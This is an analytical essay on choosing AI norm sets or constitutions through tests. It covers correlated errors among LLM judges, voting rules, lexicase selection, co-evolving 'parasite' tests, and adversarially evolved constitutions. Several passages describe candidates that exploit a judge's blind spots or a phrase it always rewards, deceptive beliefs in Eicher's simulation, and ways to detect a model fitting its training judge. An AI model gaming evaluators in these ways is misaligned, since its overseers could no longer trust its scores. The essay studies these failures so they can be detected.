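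Choosing judges from different companies did not ensure that their errors were independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was 91% to 93% accurate. At a correlation of 0.56, when one of these judges is wrong about a pair of answers, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would be about 8%.

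Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the errors more varied, raising the panel's equivalent size from 1.9 to 3.8. But more varied errors don't guarantee better verdicts. On the main collection, the three accurate judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a collection about safety, where the leading judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

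Studies also disagree on whether a panel does better than its best member. SynthAVE's panel did. In Kohli, the panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on one set of sentences, but the best judge did much better than the panel on the other two. Human annotators' errors may overlap less than the judges' do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent ones on the same items, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

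These studies examined judgments of sentences, answers and labels rather than norms, but they still give a reason not to treat nine models' approval of a norm set as nine separate pieces of evidence.

### Requiring every pass or a majority

The peak at three tests in the blind-spot example comes from requiring a norm set to pass them all. Under a majority vote, good norm sets can survive an accidental failure:

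| Tests | Share good, passing all | Good survivors | Share good, by majority | Good survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 73 | 69% | 97 |
| 5 | 77% | 59 | 80% | 99 |
| 9 | 68% | 39 | 84% | 100 |

With three tests, requiring a norm set to pass all of them leaves a smaller share of bad norm sets among the survivors than a majority vote does, but it rejects a quarter of the good ones. With nine tests, the majority vote does better on both measures. Neither rule gets past the 85% ceiling, because a norm set in the tests' shared blind spot passes every test.

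More elaborate ways of weighing votes have not helped much. Kohli tried several established methods, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depends on how many judges share the errors. If most judges fail together, it helps to give less credit for agreement among judges whose errors usually coincide, whereas if a small group fails together, it helps to look for support outside that group. When a small group fails together, the average correlation can fall while majority verdicts get worse, so the correlation alone is not enough to choose the rule. They suggest choosing it with a small set of trusted examples. When they tried this on eight new collections, they ended up with a plain majority every time.

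### Average, worst score or random order?

Tests that give graded scores allow other rules. Suppose three tests rate four norm sets from 0 to 10:

| Norm set | Fairness | Safety | Output | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | 2 |

Ranking by average score puts A first, because its strength in fairness and safety makes up for its low output. Averaging reduces independent noise well, but it lets high scores offset a serious fault, as productivity offset violence in the grid world's formula. Ranking by the worst score puts B first. Requiring at least 5 on every test also leaves only B, because a norm set passes every test exactly when its worst score reaches the pass mark. These two rules prevent trade-offs, but they allow one badly designed or very noisy test to exclude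 the best norm sets.

Evolutionary computing has a rule that avoids adding scores together. Lexicase selection chooses a parent for the next generation as follows:

1. Put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the next test, and continue in the same way.
4. Stop when one candidate remains. If several are left after the last test, pick one at random.

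The program shuffles the tests again for each parent. In the example, A, C and D each become parents a third of the time, and B never does. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) notes that the method sometimes selects specialists with poor average scores. Such specialists can be useful in a search. According to *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021), candidates that do well on different parts of the test can coexist in the population, which leaves more variety for later generations to combine.

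Lexicase selection can also treat every case as a separate test, which protects norms for rare situations. Suppose one norm set handles an emergency but fails two ordinary cases, while its only rival fails the emergency but handles both ordinary cases, and they tie on the other 397. The rival always wins on average score. Under lexicase selection, the first norm set wins whenever the emergency comes before both ordinary cases in the random order, which happens a third of the time.

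The same feature also helps norm sets that exploit a single test. If C scores 10 for fairness because of a phrase that the fairness judge always rewards, it still becomes a parent a third of the time, although it would be rejected under selection by either the average or the worst score. A drafter could therefore use lexicase selection to choose parents and a stricter rule, such as the worst score, to choose the norm set that people will follow.

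*The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) cites evidence that lexicase selection finds more solutions, and solutions that work better on new cases, than tournament selection, which typically compares candidates by their total error. That evidence comes from evolving computer programs, where a known correct output shows whether a specialist's descendants solve the problem. Norms seldom have known correct answers, so a drafter would need separate evidence that the extra variety leads to better norms.

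## Do tests that change in response to the candidates help?

A search that reuses the same tests will eventually find norm sets that score well because of what the tests miss. A drafter can also change the tests by looking for new cases that the current norm sets handle badly. Computer scientists call this co-evolution when candidates and tests both evolve and each side's score depends on the other. It can find rare faults much faster than a fixed set of cases, if the tester can recognise a real fault.

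### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and the same list has to sort any input. For 16 numbers, researchers had reduced the shortest known list from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and nobody had improved on that by 1990.

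Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks without evolving the tests. The program scored each network by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, kept the better half, then recombined and mutated the survivors. It repeated this for up to 5,000 generations, and the best network needed 65 comparisons.

He then added a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 inputs. Networks and parasites shared a grid, and each network had to sort the inputs of the parasite at its location. The parasite earned a point for every input the network failed to sort. Both populations reproduced according to their scores. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

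Hillis gives two reasons for the gain. One is that random tests had become too easy. After a few generations, almost every network sorted most inputs, so their scores barely differed. Suppose a network fails on 10 of the 65,536 possible inputs of zeros and ones. A random set of 20 inputs would reveal the fault about 0.3% of the time, while a parasite that contains one of those 10 reveals it every time.

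The other reason is that the parasites kept the networks from getting stuck. Without them, a few good designs took over the population, and any further improvement required a change that made the networks worse at first. With parasites, when a design became common, inputs that exposed its fault spread. This lowered its score, so other designs could compete.

Hillis reports the best results rather than averages over a stated number of runs. The parasites also reduced the computation needed for testing, which made longer runs practical, so extra generations may account for part of the gain. However, he says that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster.

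Unlike norms, sorting networks can be tested conclusively. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones can sort anything, so 65,536 checks show whether a 16-input network works. A parasite scores a point only when the network has failed. The test therefore has no validity error, and changing the inputs only makes it better at finding real faults.

### When the judge is wrong

A tester looking for bad norms needs a judge to say which verdicts are bad, and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the norm set's mistakes. The tester looks for cases where the norm set and the judge disagree.

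| Norm set's error rate | Disagreements where the norm set is wrong | Disagreements where the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% | 84% |

Most of the cases the tester finds early on are real faults in the norms, but once the norms are better than the judge, most are the judge's mistakes. A drafter who then revises the norms to satisfy the judge makes them worse.

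In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) mathematically analyzed a related process in which people alternate between fitting a model and collecting new data in response to it. They proved that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Their results are even more pessimistic when some labels are wrong, for example because annotators disagree.

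### Cycles and unbeatable tests

Co-evolution can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) examines cases where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every step looks like progress, but the population keeps returning to strategies it has already tried.

This could happen to a committee that writes rules for boundary disputes. Under its first rule, written agreements decide the case, so people forge them. Under the second, witnesses decide it, so people bring friends as witnesses. Under the third, the most recent use of the land decides it, so people move their fences. The committee could stop the fence-moving by going back to written agreements. Each revision defeats the current trick, but after three revisions the committee has its original rule again.

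The committee could avoid this by testing every new rule against all the old tricks, which would show that none of its three rules stops all three tricks. Programmers use a similar remedy called a "hall of fame", which keeps past winners as permanent opponents. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) points out that cycles are not always harmful, since they can preserve variety. But according to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), earlier experiments with competing populations had shown no evidence of lasting overall progress. That judgment fits contests such as predator against prey better than Hillis's networks, which did improve by an outside measure.

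One side may also become too strong for the other to learn from, which researchers call disengagement. If every norm set fails every test, all the scores are equal and selection can't favor one norm set over another. Changes are then random, so even a population close to the best possible one is likely to get worse, according to *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003).

Hillis's scoring rule encourages this, because a parasite scores highest when the network fails on all its inputs. A test is most useful when some candidates pass it and others fail. If a share p of norm sets pass, two random norm sets get different results with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when half of them pass, 18% when a tenth pass and zero when none do. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to moderate the parasites. A drafter could do so by giving the most credit to cases that about half the norm sets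 fail. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tested moderated parasites on sorting networks and reported results suggesting that the method can help with practical problems.

These failures seem likely in a search over norms. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) explains that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side, and that over-specialisation is more likely when candidates have several objectives, as norms usually do. It is also easier to invent a dilemma with no acceptable answer than to write a norm set that resolves every dilemma. Pagie and Mitchell found evidence that even high-quality strategies from a co-evolutionary search can become less general.

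### Changing the questions in Eicher's simulation

In Eicher's simulation, each belief has a signal and a true value, and only the signal affects the test. The test changes in three scenarios. The first adds questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that have become common. The second gradually raises the correlation between signal and true value, making the test more accurate. The third does both and also allows mutation. Eicher compared each scenario with a baseline with a fixed test and exact copying, using 53 runs per scenario.

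The targeted questions alone lowered true value by 0.060 and left the score almost unchanged. Eicher suggests that they may disrupt the population until it adapts. A simpler explanation is that deceptive beliefs have high signals, so under the scoring rule as published, a question aimed at one rewards the models that hold it. Similarly, if a drafter suspects that a constitution flatters its judges, asking those judges more questions about the flattering passages won't help.

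The table compares the other two scenarios with the baseline. The settings come from Eicher's earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, and may differ slightly from those of the published run.

| | More accurate test alone | Combined scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.101 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| Change in true value | +0.048 (borderline) | +0.122 |
| Change in deceptive ratio | −0.044 | −0.087 |
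| Mutation | None | 1% per belief |
| Targeted questions | No | Yes |
| Target for the correlation | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Generations between improvements | 20 | 18 |

Eicher treats the lower score in the first column as a real drawback, because developers prefer high-scoring models. Part of the drop is only a change of scale. When the signal follows true value more closely, deceptive beliefs lose signal, so the same model scores lower without being any worse.

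Eicher credits the combined result to a synergy between mutation, targeted questions and better accuracy. The experiment cannot confirm this because, as Eicher acknowledges, it did not test the interventions in pairs. The combined scenario also had a higher target, more frequent updates and a different rule for which beliefs the questions activate. Mutation and a more accurate test might have been enough without the targeted questions, since exact copying soon leaves no differences between candidates for a better test to detect. The targeted questions did harm when used alone, and the results do not show that they helped in combination.

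The paper's conclusion also says that the combined scenario significantly improved all three measures, including the score, but in its results the score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.006. The score is not evidence of synergy either. Mutation alone raised it by 0.150 and the more accurate test alone lowered it by 0.101, so adding the two effects would give a rise of 0.049, compared with the slight fall in the combined scenario.

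The beliefs improved, but only to a limited extent. With the earlier write-up's settings, about 42% of beliefs are deceptive at the start, so a reduction of 0.087 would leave roughly a third deceptive.

A more serious limitation is that the program gives the tester knowledge that a real tester would have to find. It uses every belief's true value to choose the targeted questions and to make the signal more accurate. The increase in accuracy may have been small. If each update closes 5% of the distance to the target, as the settings suggest, the correlation would have reached only about 0.2 by the end. Even a modest gain may therefore be valuable. But a drafter has no list of true values to bring the test closer to, and would not need a test with such a list.

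### Constitutions that evolve against each other

A tester can also be an opponent with rules of its own. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar and colleagues divided six agents into two teams, Blue and Red, each with its own constitution. In every generation, a language model revised Blue's constitution against Red's current one and then Red's against Blue's. In some experiments, Blue kept the cooperative constitution from the earlier grid world, and only Red's evolved.

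The grid world was larger than before, eight squares by eight, and had no Overseer. Each team's score used the earlier weights for productivity, survival and conflict, but conflict now counted only attacks within a team. Red started with Zero-Sum rules like those in the earlier study.

At first the search rewarded Red only for its own score, which Red raised from 0.483 to 0.602 by the seventh generation by gathering resources for its own projects. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. Kumar and colleagues cite the correlation between the two scores, +0.088, as evidence that there was no adversarial pressure. Blue's steady score is better evidence, because a correlation from 30 generations is imprecise and the true figure could be as low as about −0.3.

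They then rewarded Red for its score minus Blue's, so that harming Blue became worthwhile:

| Red's search rewards | Blue's constitution | Blue's score | Red's lead over Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's own score | Fixed | 0.65 to 0.73 | −0.24 to −0.05 after generation 7 |
| Red's score minus Blue's | Fixed | 0.54 to 0.73 | −0.27 on average |
| Score difference, for both teams | Evolving | −0.22 to 0.34 | −0.005 on average |

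Blue's scores in the last two rows come from seven generations that the paper lists for each experiment. The ranges for Red's lead in the first row come from the two teams' published ranges.

Scoring the difference between Red and Blue restored conflict, and Blue's score fell further in some generations, but Red did not get better at getting ahead. Red was 0.27 behind on average when the search rewarded a lead, and never more than about 0.24 behind after generation 7 when Blue's score didn't count. Attacking uses turns that Red could spend gathering, and the search did not find attacks that made up for the lost gathering.

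When both constitutions evolved, the teams ended up closer together, at much lower scores. Blue finished at 0.191 and Red at 0.383, a total of 0.57, whereas the total had never fallen below 1.09 when Red was rewarded for its own score. (The paper's comparison of environments gives Red's final score as 0.192, which was the size of its lead. Some reported scores are also below −0.2, the lowest value the published formula allows, so the program must differ from it in some way.)

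A correctly calculated score difference can still mislead a drafter. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues set the success rate of attacks at 5% for a lone agent and 60% for an agent with a teammate nearby. Red's average lead over Blue dropped from −0.27 to −0.66, which they present as a useful defence. Red did worse, but the listed scores do not show that Blue benefited. Over the seven generations listed for each version, Blue averaged 0.56 with the defence and 0.64 without it.

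According to Kumar and colleagues, the public goods game needed no change to the scoring because all the players share one pool. Blue began with generous rules and Red with free-riding ones, and after 30 generations both scored about 0.78. They also converged near that level with three other multipliers. Kumar and colleagues argue that Blue's punishments forced Red to contribute, but the scoring formula alone may explain the result. The score rises with use of the pool, falls with free-riding within a team and cannot exceed 0.8 in this game, so a search for high scores would tend to turn free-riders into contributors even if nobody punished them.

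### Two evaluation runs or five

Kumar and colleagues also gave Red a purely destructive aim, with a reward of 1 minus Blue's score, while Blue's constitution stayed fixed. With two test runs per candidate, Red reduced Blue's score to 0.129 by generation 5. Red then became less effective, and Blue's score rose back to 0.492 by generation 30. Meanwhile, Red's constitution grew from about six rules to eight or nine and regained rules for productive work, although such work was not part of the reward.

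With five runs per candidate, Blue's score stayed between 0.13 and 0.40. Averaging five runs instead of two reduces the standard deviation of the noise by more than a third, which makes it easier for selection to discard harmless rewrites. A longer search did not have the same benefit. Over 60 generations with two runs per candidate, Red was most harmful at generation 23 and had lost most of that gain by the end.

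Kumar and colleagues conclude that noise acts together with the language model's tendency to write productive rules. In Price equation terms, rewriting pushed Red's rules towards cooperation in each generation, and selection had to be accurate enough to push them back. Each version of the experiment was run only once, so five is a sensible minimum for this setting, not a general threshold.

Even the better search was a weak adversary. The cooperative constitution had kept its lead against evolved rules for 30 generations. But when Kumar and colleagues wrote a 20-line program that moves towards the nearest opponent and attacks, it eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8, which reduced Blue's score to zero. Passing an adversarial test is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the adversary is good at finding faults.

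Kumar and colleagues explicitly do not claim that adversarially evolved cooperative rules are more robust than those evolved in a cooperative setting. To find out, they would have to test both kinds against an opponent that neither had met, which they did not do. Blue's low final score does not support the adversarially evolved rules, but it is not conclusive evidence against them either, because Blue was facing a different Red by then.

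### What a useful adversary needs

Hillis's parasites were useful because they earned points only for exposing real sorting errors, which matched the criterion. Red's goal of getting ahead of Blue is much less closely related to whether Blue has good rules. A drafter would do better to reward a tester for finding situations where following the norms leads to a result that people would reject on reflection. The tester should also have to show that some other norm set handles the case better, since otherwise it can collect points for dilemmas that nobody could resolve.

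The tester's findings also have to be repeatable. If a simulated society collapses in one run out of two, the cause may be the norm set or bad luck. Rerunning the case takes much less work than rewriting a sound norm, and it prevents the tester from earning points for accidents.

Neither precaution shows whether the norms are improving overall, because both sides' scores depend on the current opponent. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) describes this as a gap between subjective fitness, which comes from the interactions, and an objective measure such as performance on new cases. A drafter therefore needs a check that neither population can influence. Old winners, old attacks and cases set aside before the search begins are easy sources of such checks.

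*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect problems while a search is still running. A language model learns to satisfy a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers, without affecting the training. A growing gap between the two judges' grades suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

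A drafter could apply this to norms by scoring each round's winning constitution with both the judge used in the search and an outside judge. If the search judge's scores rise from 60 to 80 to 90 while the outside judge's go from 55 to 65 to 63, the last round probably improved the constitution's fit to the test more than its quality. The comparison fails if the two judges share a blind spot, or once the drafter uses the results to guide the next rewrite.

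### Is an adversary with a fixed aim still a fixed filter?

One objection is that a changing test with a fixed aim is only a more elaborate fixed filter. Hillis's search rewarded inputs by the same rule in every generation, even as the inputs changed. A norm set that survives such a search has passed one permanent test, which is whether this kind of tester, guided by this judge, can find a fault in it.

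The objection is correct about validity error. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its rubric as the model it scores changes, because an old rubric stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The program that writes the rubrics still learns from a frozen judge, so new criteria can make that judge's preferences more specific and easier to check, but they can't reveal a fault the judge always overlooks. A persistent adversary may make matters worse by finding the rare cases where the judge is most mistaken.

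Tests that change in response to the candidates can help with sampling error, even if their aim stays the same. If one situation in 10,000 exposes a norm's fault, 400 random cases will miss it about 96% of the time. A tester that learns from near misses may find it quickly. For faults that the judge can recognise, this advantage over random sampling is often large enough to matter.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that competition between a model and the generator of its rubrics can provide an informative learning signal without external supervision. This competition can keep the tests usefully difficult. But if norms and tests change only in response to each other, with no fixed aim, they could settle on standards that no one outside the process would accept, and the scores would not reveal this.

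People can instead change the aim for a reason, as they do in reflective equilibrium. An adversary can supply surprising cases for a reader to judge. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined written specifications for AI models using scenarios where values conflict. The scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguous passages, and strong disagreement between models' responses predicted problems in the text well. A drafter can read such a passage and decide what it should require without first having a score that gives the right answer.

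A drafter can abuse this freedom by changing the aim whenever a favourite norm fails. Any norm can then pass, much as Kant's borrower could get his maxim to pass by adding conditions to it. The reason for the change should therefore also apply to norms the drafter dislikes, and the drafter should run the revised test on the norms that the old one rejected.
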